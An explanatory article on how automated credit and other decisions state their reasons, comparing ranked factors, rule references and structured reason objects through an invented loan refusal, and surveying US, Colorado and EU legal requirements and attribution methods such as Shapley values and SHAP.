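# How automated decisions state their reasons: ranked factors, rule references and structured reason objects

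## The decision, the person it affects and three ways of giving reasons

Banks, welfare offices, universities and employers use software to decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a place or a job, or to advise the staff who decide. The software takes recorded facts about a person and returns a result, such as an approval, a refusal or a score. The organisation often sends reasons with the result, because the law requires it or because people ask. An *explanation payload* is this set of reasons in any form, such as three lines in a letter, a reference to a policy clause or a data file for another program to open.

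The obvious reader is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The same payload may also be read by a caseworker or other human reviewer when someone asks for a second look, an adviser or court in a dispute, or an auditor checking how the system treats people in general. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to fit the detail and language to the reader. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording can differ. In its example, a loan applicant reads about a missed card payment and an income below the threshold, while a developer reads that recent defaults added 0.80, and credit history 0.60, to a score on a logarithmic scale.

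Some people read the reasons on behalf of the decision subject. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, compare the caseworker's role to a physician's. A patient with an unexplained headache knows the details of their own life but not which ones are relevant, and needs someone who can ask about them.

### How the systems reach a decision

A *scorecard* is a table of points. Each *feature*, meaning one input such as income or card use, is divided into bands that carry points, and the lender compares an applicant's total with a pass mark. MathWorks' software documentation page *About Credit Scorecards* includes time at the current job among its standard examples of features. The points usually come from a statistical fit to the records of past borrowers. In a sample card from *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin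 and Naeven, 2026), a person with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points and a person with two or more gets minus 29. Fitted points can look odd. On the same card, a monthly income of up to 3,000 gets minus 4 points while a missing income figure gets 2, which few people writing a policy by hand would choose.

A *rule engine* applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as "refuse if the applicant has held the job for less than 12 months." Past cases don't affect the outcome unless someone rewrites a condition. The program can log which condition decided the case.

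With a *learned model*, a training algorithm builds much of the path from facts to result out of past cases. Lenders often use gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees made of yes-or-no splits. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the model adds up their outputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compares these trees with a conventional scorecard, on which using 85 per cent of a credit limit counts the same in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. Trees can let the weight of card use vary with the rest of the file. No single entry in the model then holds the points for card use, so somebody has to compute an *attribution* for each feature, a number giving that feature's share of the output for one case.

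A *language model* receives the application, and perhaps the lending policy, as text. A neural network computes probabilities for the next word fragment from all the text so far, the program picks a fragment, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. This process produces both the decision and the paragraph of reasons. The reasons may come before or after the decision, but in either case they may not describe the computation that produced it.

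Poretschkin and Naeven rank learning systems by how much of the route from input to output was determined by data. Fixed mappings written by people are at level 0. A regression whose form people chose and whose coefficients come from data is at level 1, or level 2 if software also selects the features. Decision trees are at level 3, and deep neural networks and language models are at level 4. The levels only roughly track how hard it is to read reasons directly from a system. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that even the models specialists call interpretable take some training to follow.

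### One refusal in three forms

In an invented case, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose file shows card balances at 90 per cent of the limit, two missed payments, an income of 2,400 a month and 7 months in the current job. The last figure should be 19 months. The employer changed its name seven months ago, and the payroll data the lender buys listed the new name as a new employer.

In version A a scorecard decides, with a pass mark of 65.

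| Feature | On file | Points | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 90% of limit | 10 | 60 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 15 | 55 |
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 20 | 45 |
| Months in current job | 7 | 15 | 35 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **195** |

A job held for 12 to 35 months earns 25 points on this scorecard instead of 15. With the correct figure, the total would have been 70 and the applicant would have received the loan.

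Version B uses a rule engine instead of a score. A written rule requires at least 12 months in the current job. The file shows fewer than 12, but the true figure would meet the requirement.

*Ranked factors* are a short list of the features that counted most towards the result, in order of weight. For version A the lender ranks the features by points lost against the most possible, and prints the top three:

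> 1. Card balances too high compared with limits (C01)
> 2. Missed payments (C07)
> 3. Income too low (C12)

The label at the end of each line is a *reason code*, a fixed identifier with standard wording that stands for one reason. The applicant has no cause to object to any of the lines, since each is true of both the file and the applicant's life. Job length, at 20 points lost, comes fourth and is left off the list. The mistake accounts for 10 of those 20 points, twice the shortfall that led to the refusal. A fourth line might not have helped much either. "Time in current job too short" contains no number, and a person who has been in the job for 19 months could take it to mean that the lender prefers people who have stayed longer.

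A *rule reference* is a pointer to the law, policy clause or coded rule that the organisation gives as the ground of the decision. In version B it could look like this:

> Refused under Lending Policy, clause 4.2: applicants must have held their current job for at least 12 months.

Now the applicant notices at once that 19 is more than 12, but doesn't know what smaller number the lender used or where that number came from.

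A *structured reason object* is a machine-readable record with named fields for such things as the result, the facts, the rule, the sources and the remedies. For version B a short one might contain:

```
result: refused      rule: Lending Policy 4.2, months_in_job >= 12
fact: months_in_job = 7      source: payroll file, employer start date
remedy: send proof of employment to the review team within 30 days
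```

Here the applicant can see the 7, guess from the source that the change of name caused it, and find out where to send a contract.

The usefulness of a reason depends on the kind of system as well as the format, so we can't assume that structured objects are always better than rule references, or rule references better than ranked factors. A rule reference in version A might read "refused under clause 2.1, score below 65", which is accurate but nearly useless. A structured object for version A could list all four features with their values and points, so anyone reading it could see the 7. If it held only the three codes in the letter, its fields would add nothing. In this case the applicant's chances depend on whether the lender discloses the recorded fact, or at least a threshold to compare with the true value.

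### What a reader may want to do with the reasons

Readers who only want to correct an error need to see the facts on file, and often they cannot. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that applicants typically know only the details they entered themselves, while lenders also use their own databases and public records, which may be about someone else with the same name. The White House's *Notice and Explanation*, an archived page of American government guidance, describes a benefits system that turned people away because of data entry errors and other flaws. These problems came to light only after someone demanded an explanation of the system.

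*Contestation* is an attempt to overturn a past decision because it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define wrongness in terms of the decision maker's own aims. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A decision is "normatively correct" if it equals *y*, but nobody knows *y* when the decision is made, so the lender accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. Given the applicant's true features *x*, approval is "epistemically correct" if the true probability of repayment *p(x)* exceeds τ. The lender has only an estimate *p̂* and the features on file *x̃*, and it approves if *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

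In the invented case, the true features *x* include 19 months and the recorded features *x̃* include 7. If the lender's scorecard yields approval on *x* and refusal on *x̃*, the refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard, and the lender can deny this only by doubting the scorecard. The applicant in version A can make this strong argument as soon as they learn about the recorded 7.

Correction is distinct from contestation, because correcting a figure may leave the decision unchanged. If the pass mark had been 75, the lender could have changed 7 to 19, rerun the case, reached 70 and refused again. An applicant may also contest a decision when every figure on file is right, for instance by showing that both missed payments fell during a stay in hospital. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision, and base their definition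 on the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. The bare rule reference in version B is enough for the applicant to meet that lower standard.

*Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) links it to two questions that a refused loan applicant asks: why the lender refused, and how to get the loan later. The usual answer to the second question is a *counterfactual statement*, which names a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. In version A, the statement might be that lower card balances would have earned the missing 5 points.

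According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse takes the decision to be valid, while contestation starts from the thought that it may not be. Huang and Grote add that the two parties cooperate in recourse but are opponents in contestation, and that different facts are useful for each. An applicant seeking recourse can pay down a credit card but cannot change their race, whereas a decision's dependence on race would give grounds for contesting it.

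Someone with a grievance who gets advice on recourse instead may wait unnecessarily. In version B of the invented case, the lender could truthfully advise the applicant to come back in five months, when the file will show 12, even though the applicant met that condition seven months ago.

A single payload cannot show whether the lender ought to be deciding in this way at all. That depends partly on whether less than a year in a job really predicts default, and on how many other applicants work for firms that changed their names. An auditor with ten thousand payloads might make some progress on these questions. Huang and Grote treat legitimacy as a question about the whole model and put the burden of proof on developers and decision makers. In their view, laypeople are entitled to assurance that competent experts have checked the model.

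*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that advocates have hoped explanations would serve nearly all these ends at once. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four kinds of explanation: factual, normative, actionable and institutional (who approved and who supervises the decision). It warns that supplying one does not automatically supply the others.

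### Plausible, justifying and faithful reasons

Suppose the lender in version B had written that the applicant's income was too low. The income is modest, so the applicant would probably have believed it. The reason is *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing, but income did not affect the result, because the rule engine has no condition on it. The reason therefore lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the system's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case where legal consequences depend on it. Their example is a judge who mistakes such an account for the reasoning behind a prediction of reoffending.

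Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users do better but teach them nothing about how the system worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates utility from both plausibility and faithfulness. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would also ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

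A faithful reason can still rest on false information. "Your file shows 7 months and the rule requires 12" is a faithful account of version B, even though the 7 is wrong. It is also the most helpful sentence the lender could write for the applicant, because it shows them the incorrect figure.

A *justifying* reason is a reason for thinking the decision acceptable. Miller (2017) notes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification need not describe how anyone reached the decision. (Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the defence of a whole model, but most other writers also apply it to single decisions.) The lender might say that people new in a job lose it more often and that the 12-month rule protects them from debts they could not repay. According to legal literature cited in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), someone who gives a reason for a decision typically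 invokes a rule or principle broader than the decision, and other people can then hold them to it.

A stated reason may hide the real motive. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby people to support the local economy. This sounds public-spirited but may conceal a wish to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

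Górski nonetheless thinks a refused borrower should get a justification. On this view, giving the borrower a list of model weights is like explaining a court ruling by the pattern of neurons that fired in the judge's brain. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people need transparency about a decision's rationale, as well as about the system, to contest it. The invented case supports them up to a point, since an applicant who thinks the 12-month rule is unfair has to know its purpose. But a justification that only defended the rule might not have exposed the mistake, because it could have left out the 7. Górski wants a justification to set out the facts of the case along with the legal and contractual provisions, and a letter that did so should have included the 7.

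## What the law requires a statement of reasons to contain

A lender can obey the law without writing the letter Górski wants. American credit law requires a few named factors, a new Colorado statute requires a description of the software's role, and European Union law requires an account of how the software used the person's data. The applicant in the invented case would be much more likely to find out that the lender's file lists 7 months under some of these laws than under others.

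### Principal reasons in American credit law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses the application, it must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must do all this in writing unless it received no more than 150 applications in the previous year.

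The regulation expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or policies, or only that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The rule reference in version A, "Refused under clause 2.1, score below 65," would therefore break the law. So would a letter in version B that cited only the number of clause 4.2. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these rules, a lender whose system automatically refuses applicants because of one item in the record, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that item. In version B, the item is time in the current job.

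The commentary also sets what amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness: reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." A lender that gave low income as a reason in version B would breach this rule. If a lender scores every application and then has staff judge the ones that pass, its reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give an incomplete form as its reason.

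The commentary requires much less explanation of what a factor means. A lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." It must name "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. The reason in version B could therefore be just "length of employment," without the 7 or the 12, and the applicant might not notice the mistake.

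Regulation B sets no number of reasons, though the commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give every principal reason. In version A, job length ranked fourth by points lost. Whether it counts as a principal reason depends on how the lender measures the loss, and the commentary accepts more than one method.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fills part of the gap. A lender that relied on information from outside its own files and the application must disclose this, so the applicant might learn that bought data played a part. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. The statute defines key factors as ranked by their effect on the score, while Regulation B prescribes no order for the reasons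 it requires. The key factors can differ from those reasons because a credit score may be only one of the things a lender considers, and the commentary doesn't let lenders send the key factors in place of the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports, and it lets people dispute errors with the agency that supplied a report.

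Regulation B's section on notices does not give applicants a right to have a decision reconsidered, but the notices can indirectly help them challenge it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) described the notices as a way to detect discrimination and to let people "rectify mistakes made by creditors," citing a Senate report on the 1976 amendments. A notice that omits the values the creditor recorded does little to help an applicant correct a mistake in one of them.

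### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The commentary discusses scoring systems and human judgment but doesn't mention learned models, which the bureau addressed in two circulars. The first, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), says that lenders using complex algorithms must still give reasons, even if they don't understand their own model well enough to do so.

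Circular 2023-03 covers the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Under Regulation B, a lender already could not comply by just ticking the closest reason on the form. The regulation gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks, which should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references." The circular extended this reasoning to less familiar data. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the kind of shop or the goods bought.

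The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The legal duty did not change, since the statute, the regulation and the commentary all remain in force. Circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outsiders, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. But lenders and borrowers no longer have the regulator's public view of how specific a reason drawn from unusual data must be. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason now has more room to argue that this is enough, and a customer who disagrees must rely on the word "specific" and the older examples.

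The bureau amended Regulation B twice in 2026. The first rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out in April and concerns disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not address the requirements for notices, but it may change what a borrower can do with one. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral policy can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group. If the 12-month rule shut out far more women than men, a notice that named job length could once have been the first clue for a disparate impact claim, but the bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims.

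The second rule, from May, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report on small-business loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Small firms keep their own right to reasons, but auditors will have less information for finding patterns across many refusals.

### Colorado's description of the software's role

Colorado took a different approach in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never implemented. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that new Californian rules on automated decisions start on the same day.

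The Colorado Act covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exemptions for some insurers and health-care bodies. It applies to technology that uses computation on personal data to produce an output for use in decisions about people. A scorecard or a rule engine fits this definition, but a spreadsheet that needs human analysis does not. The output must also "materially influence" the decision by affecting the outcome as more than a trivial factor. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reported that the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 offered two alternative tests for whether the human judgment in a decision was independent of the software, one of which would have made it easier for organisations to place their systems outside the Act.

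After an unfavourable decision the organisation has 30 days to send three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it
- instructions for requesting more information about the software and its inputs
- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review

The wording of the Colorado Act alone might allow a lender to satisfy the first item by writing that scoring software assessed the application and that the score led to the refusal. This would not count as a reason under Regulation B. The Act uses the phrase "principal factors" only in its definition of human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, and so may know more about the refusal than the person who asked for the review.

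The Act would also let the applicant in the invented case write back to ask for the name, version and developer of the software and for the types, categories and sources of the data, which might reveal the payroll file. They could also ask how to obtain their data and correct errors in it. The 7 would qualify for correction, but the total of 60 points would not, because the Act exempts opinions, predictions and scores. The applicant could then ask for reconsideration by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, looks at the available primary evidence, and does not default to the software's output. Evidence such as an employment contract would quickly settle the question in version B. But the lender must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and it may withhold trade secrets from its disclosures if it tells the applicant it has done so.

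Lenders don't have to send two letters if the contents of the federal notice also meet Colorado's requirements. The Act suggests adding a short statement to that notice about the software and how to learn more. A Colorado borrower may therefore learn the factor from the notice required by federal law and also have a way to obtain the recorded figure under state law.

The legislature left the details of the disclosures to the attorney general. In October 2026 Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a comment on the interim draft of the rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In Thornhill's example, which is close to version B, an applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If the applicant learns that the record showed four months of experience against a required twelve, they can question the record,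 how the employer applied the requirement or the inference it drew. Thornhill asked for reasons that are specific to the decision and that distinguish the factors behind a software output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it.

Business groups objected from the other side. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said companies needed at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw called that promise non-binding and undefined. Colorado has since adopted the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company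 may decline a request for human review.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to disclose, correct and review. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must normally give the organisation 60 days to fix it before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in fiscal year 2026-27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

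### The logic involved, under European data protection law

In the European Union, the applicant could get the 7 without any explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are taken solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Article 22 generally entitles people to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the result.

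Lawyers argued for years over whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is enough. The Court reasoned that people need the explanation to express their view and contest the decision.

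The Court also remarked that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. It left that question to the Austrian court and did not make such statements compulsory. For version B, "with 12 months in the current job the system would not have refused you" would probably be enough, and an applicant who had been in the job for 19 months would see from it that something was wrong.

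The judgment is stricter than the Colorado Act on trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

When a lender buys a score from another company, it is less obvious who must explain it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency had supplied a score to a lender that refused a loan, and the agency would not disclose which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the borrower would get no explanation of the score, because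 the lender could not give one and the agency would not have to.

Companies can also argue that a decision was not solely automated because a human took part. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this defence in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had taken part in the decisions. The court found little evidence that their role was more than symbolic and ruled that the drivers were entitled to an explanation. It reached a similar conclusion about the fraud scores Ola computed for its drivers, and it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to tell them nothing.

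### Newer European duties for credit and for AI

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that *involves* automated processing of personal data. This makes it less useful for lenders to argue that a person also took part. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, borrowers rely on the national laws that implement it. Like the Colorado Act, Article 18(8) provides for both an explanation and a review, but its explanation must cover the assessment of the borrower as well as the role of the software.

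Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system, a class that includes most software for assessing creditworthiness, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider adverse. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so borrowers may need it less than job applicants do. It also does not cover version B, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people.

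The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, on remedies, which suggests that its date did not change. But a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody can invoke the right before then.

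### Complying on paper

Górski's objection to lists of model weights also applies to these duties. A company may give a technical explanation that satisfies the law on paper but leaves the person no better able to argue against the decision. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) raises a related problem. It compares technical explanation methods with the requirements of several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability, and concludes that each field requires different properties, which existing methods do not fully provide. The methods are particularly weak on correctness, which is roughly what the first section called faithfulness. If so, a company could send a readable explanation in good faith and still misdescribe its model.

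The objection is strongest against Regulation B, because "length of employment" complies and conveys almost nothing. It is weaker against the GDPR after *CK*, because the Court refused to accept a formula as an explanation and would probably also reject a table of attributions that only specialists can read. The Court's remark about varying the data also partly answers Górski. A statement of how different data would have changed the result describes the computation rather than justifying the decision, but in version B it would expose the mistake.

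Górski is right that these laws do little to make a lender justify its rule. Regulation B expressly lets the lender leave out why a factor counted, and the Colorado Act requires the lender to describe the software's role. The European phrases "principles actually applied" and "main elements of the decision" might cover the purpose of the 12-month rule, but they don't clearly require the lender to explain it. These laws would least help an applicant who accepts the figure of 7 but thinks the rule is unfair.

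| Law | Reason it calls for | How specific | Support for a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Principal factors | Accurate and specific, but no values, thresholds or purpose | No right to review in the notice rules |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Key factors behind a credit score, in order | Up to four or five, with the score | Dispute with the reporting agency |
| Colorado Act, from 1 January 2027 | Description of the decision and the software's role | Data types and sources on request; the Act does not expressly require principal factors | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
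| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Procedure and principles actually applied | Specific to the result and intelligible; copy of the data | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Explanation of the credit assessment | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Review of assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 (start date arguable) | AI system's role and main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | No review under this article |

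## How ranked factors are computed

Regulation B requires a lender to name the principal reasons for a refusal but doesn't prescribe a method for identifying them. Every method in common use relies on a comparison. Ten points for card use is a poor result only relative to what other people scored or what the applicant could have scored. The *benchmark group* is the set of people or values used for that comparison. Changing the benchmark group can change the reasons given in the letter, even if the applicant, the model and the refusal stay the same.

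### Points lost on a scorecard

The CFPB's official commentary gives two examples of an acceptable method. In one, the lender takes the applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark and averages their points on each feature. It then names the features on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The other example works the same way but averages over all applicants. Lenders may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example.

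Some lenders measure from the maximum instead, as the lender in version A did. One practical advantage, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), is that the lender need not adjust the benchmark when it moves its pass mark. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit, drafted the framework from discussions with banks, which do not necessarily endorse every technique in it. The arithmetic is simple for a scorecard built by logistic regression. For each feature, the lender subtracts the applicant's value from the best possible value and multiplies the difference by the regression coefficient, then sorts the results, as McBurnett, Turner and colleagues describe in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*.

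Suppose the applicant in the invented case takes the same file to a stricter lender. Its scorecard uses the same four features but assigns them different points, and its pass mark is 145. The applicant scores 75. The figures in brackets show how far the applicant falls below each benchmark.

| Feature | Applicant | Just-passing average | All-applicant average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 10 | 35 (25) | 40 (30) | 60 (50) |
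| Missed payments | 15 | 45 (30) | 42 (27) | 55 (40) |
| Months in current job | 20 | 38 (18) | 30 (10) | 40 (20) |
| Monthly income | 30 | 32 (2) | 42 (12) | 55 (25) |
| **Total** | **75** | **150** | **154** | **210** |

When the benchmark is the average of people who only just pass, a three-reason notice lists missed payments, card use and time in job, in that order. With either of the other benchmarks, it lists card use, missed payments and income. People who only just pass at this lender tend to have modest incomes and long-held jobs, so the applicant's income looks normal beside theirs and the short time in the job stands out. Applicants as a whole earn more and change jobs more often.

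The two methods in the official commentary therefore give different third reasons and rank different reasons first. This makes "substantially similar" a loose test for any other method. Using the maximum meets this test here because it produces the same list as the all-applicant average. However, it is biased toward features with higher maximums, since applicants can lose more points on a feature worth up to 60 than on one worth up to 40.

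In version A, whether the applicant had any chance of finding the mistake depended on the choice of benchmark. The lender measured each feature's shortfall from the maximum, which ranked job length fourth and kept it out of a three-reason notice. The pass mark was 65, and the applicant had 60 points, including 15 for job length. Suppose the lender had instead compared the applicant with those who just passed, and that they averaged 67 points, including 25 for job length. The applicant would be 10 points behind them on job length but only 7 behind overall, and so 3 points ahead on the other three features combined. Those three features could not all have shortfalls larger than 10, so job length would have to appear in the notice.

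McBurnett and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, argue that an explanation should use only the individual consumer's data, with no benchmarks based on other people. This position suits Equifax's own neural network product, which can rank reasons by points below the maximum. But it is hard to reconcile with the official commentary, whose two example methods both use averages over other applicants.

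The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a now-archived blog post, dates the two example methods to 1982 and acknowledges that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models. The bureau later added a warning that the post describes the law incompletely.

### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because the points for one feature don't depend on the others. In a learned model the features can interact, so the lender has to decide how much of their combined effect to attribute to each.

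Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) work through this problem for the American bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They start from a reference point that the model would accept and change one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value, noting how much the output changes at each step. Because the size of each change depends on the order of the steps, they average each feature's effect over every possible order.

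Suppose a model uses two features, high card use and missed payments. Its risk score is 0 for a person with neither, 10 for a person with only one, and 40 for a person with both. The applicant has both. If we start from 0 and add card use first, the score rises by 10, and missed payments then add 30. In the opposite order, missed payments add 10 and card use adds 30. Each feature gets the average of its two contributions, which is 20, so together they account for the whole 40.

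This average is the *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to divide what they had won together. For a model with *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, *S* is either empty or contains the other feature, each with a weight of one half. For lenders, *v(S)* is usually the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have benchmark values. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's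 output and the benchmark's.

Three features can be arranged in six orders and have eight combinations of applicant and benchmark values. Each further feature doubles the number of combinations. Nair and colleagues consider the exact calculation feasible for up to about 20 features. With 20 features, it takes roughly a million runs of the model for a single reference point. Some lenders' models have thousands of features, so their software has to use shortcuts.

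A feature's Shapley value can differ from how much the risk would fall if the applicant fixed that problem. In the example each feature gets 20, but fixing either problem cuts the risk from 40 to 10, a fall of 30. If the lender refuses anyone above 25, the applicant needs to fix only one of the two, but many people would take a letter that lists both to mean that they had to fix both. Applicants who saw the values could also be misled. If the threshold were 15, they might subtract 20 from 40 and conclude that fixing one problem was not enough, though the model would approve them at 10.

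A second model can have the same Shapley values but require the opposite response. Suppose risk is 0 with neither problem and 40 with one or both. Whichever feature comes first adds 40 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 20. If both problems are present, removing only one leaves the risk at 40. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a similar case, in which a file holds two indicators of the same late payment. Each indicator adds no information once the other is known, and averaging over the two orders splits the attribution equally. Such overlaps are common in credit files, which may count the same late payment under 30 days, 60 days and amount past due.

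### SHAP, its relatives and LIME

A trained model generally cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the software has to fill them in. SHAP, the software commonly used to estimate Shapley values, offers several ways to do this. An *interventional* method uses values from the benchmark group, regardless of the applicant's other features. An *observational* method averages over the values found among people who resemble the applicant on the features that are not missing.

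Both methods have drawbacks. The interventional method can combine one person's card balance with another person's limit and usage rate, producing a record that no one could have. The observational method can give a share to a feature the model never uses because it correlates with one the model does use, which is hard to reconcile with Regulation B's accuracy requirement.

For gradient-boosted trees, lenders often use *interventional Tree SHAP*, which exploits the trees' structure to speed up the calculation. FinRegLab reports research suggesting that it explains tree models more accurately than a faster default method.

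Some lenders have begun to use *Owen values*. The lender puts similar features into groups, such as those related to late payments. The calculation then averages only over orders that keep each group's features together. The values within a group add up to the Shapley value that the group would get if it were a single feature.

*Integrated gradients* is the usual choice for neural networks. The software moves in small steps along a straight line from a reference point to the applicant's values. At each step it measures how fast the output changes with each feature, then adds up the changes for each feature. The method only works for models whose output varies smoothly, which excludes ordinary decision trees. The line can also pass through combinations of values that real people rarely have, and the result depends heavily on the reference point.

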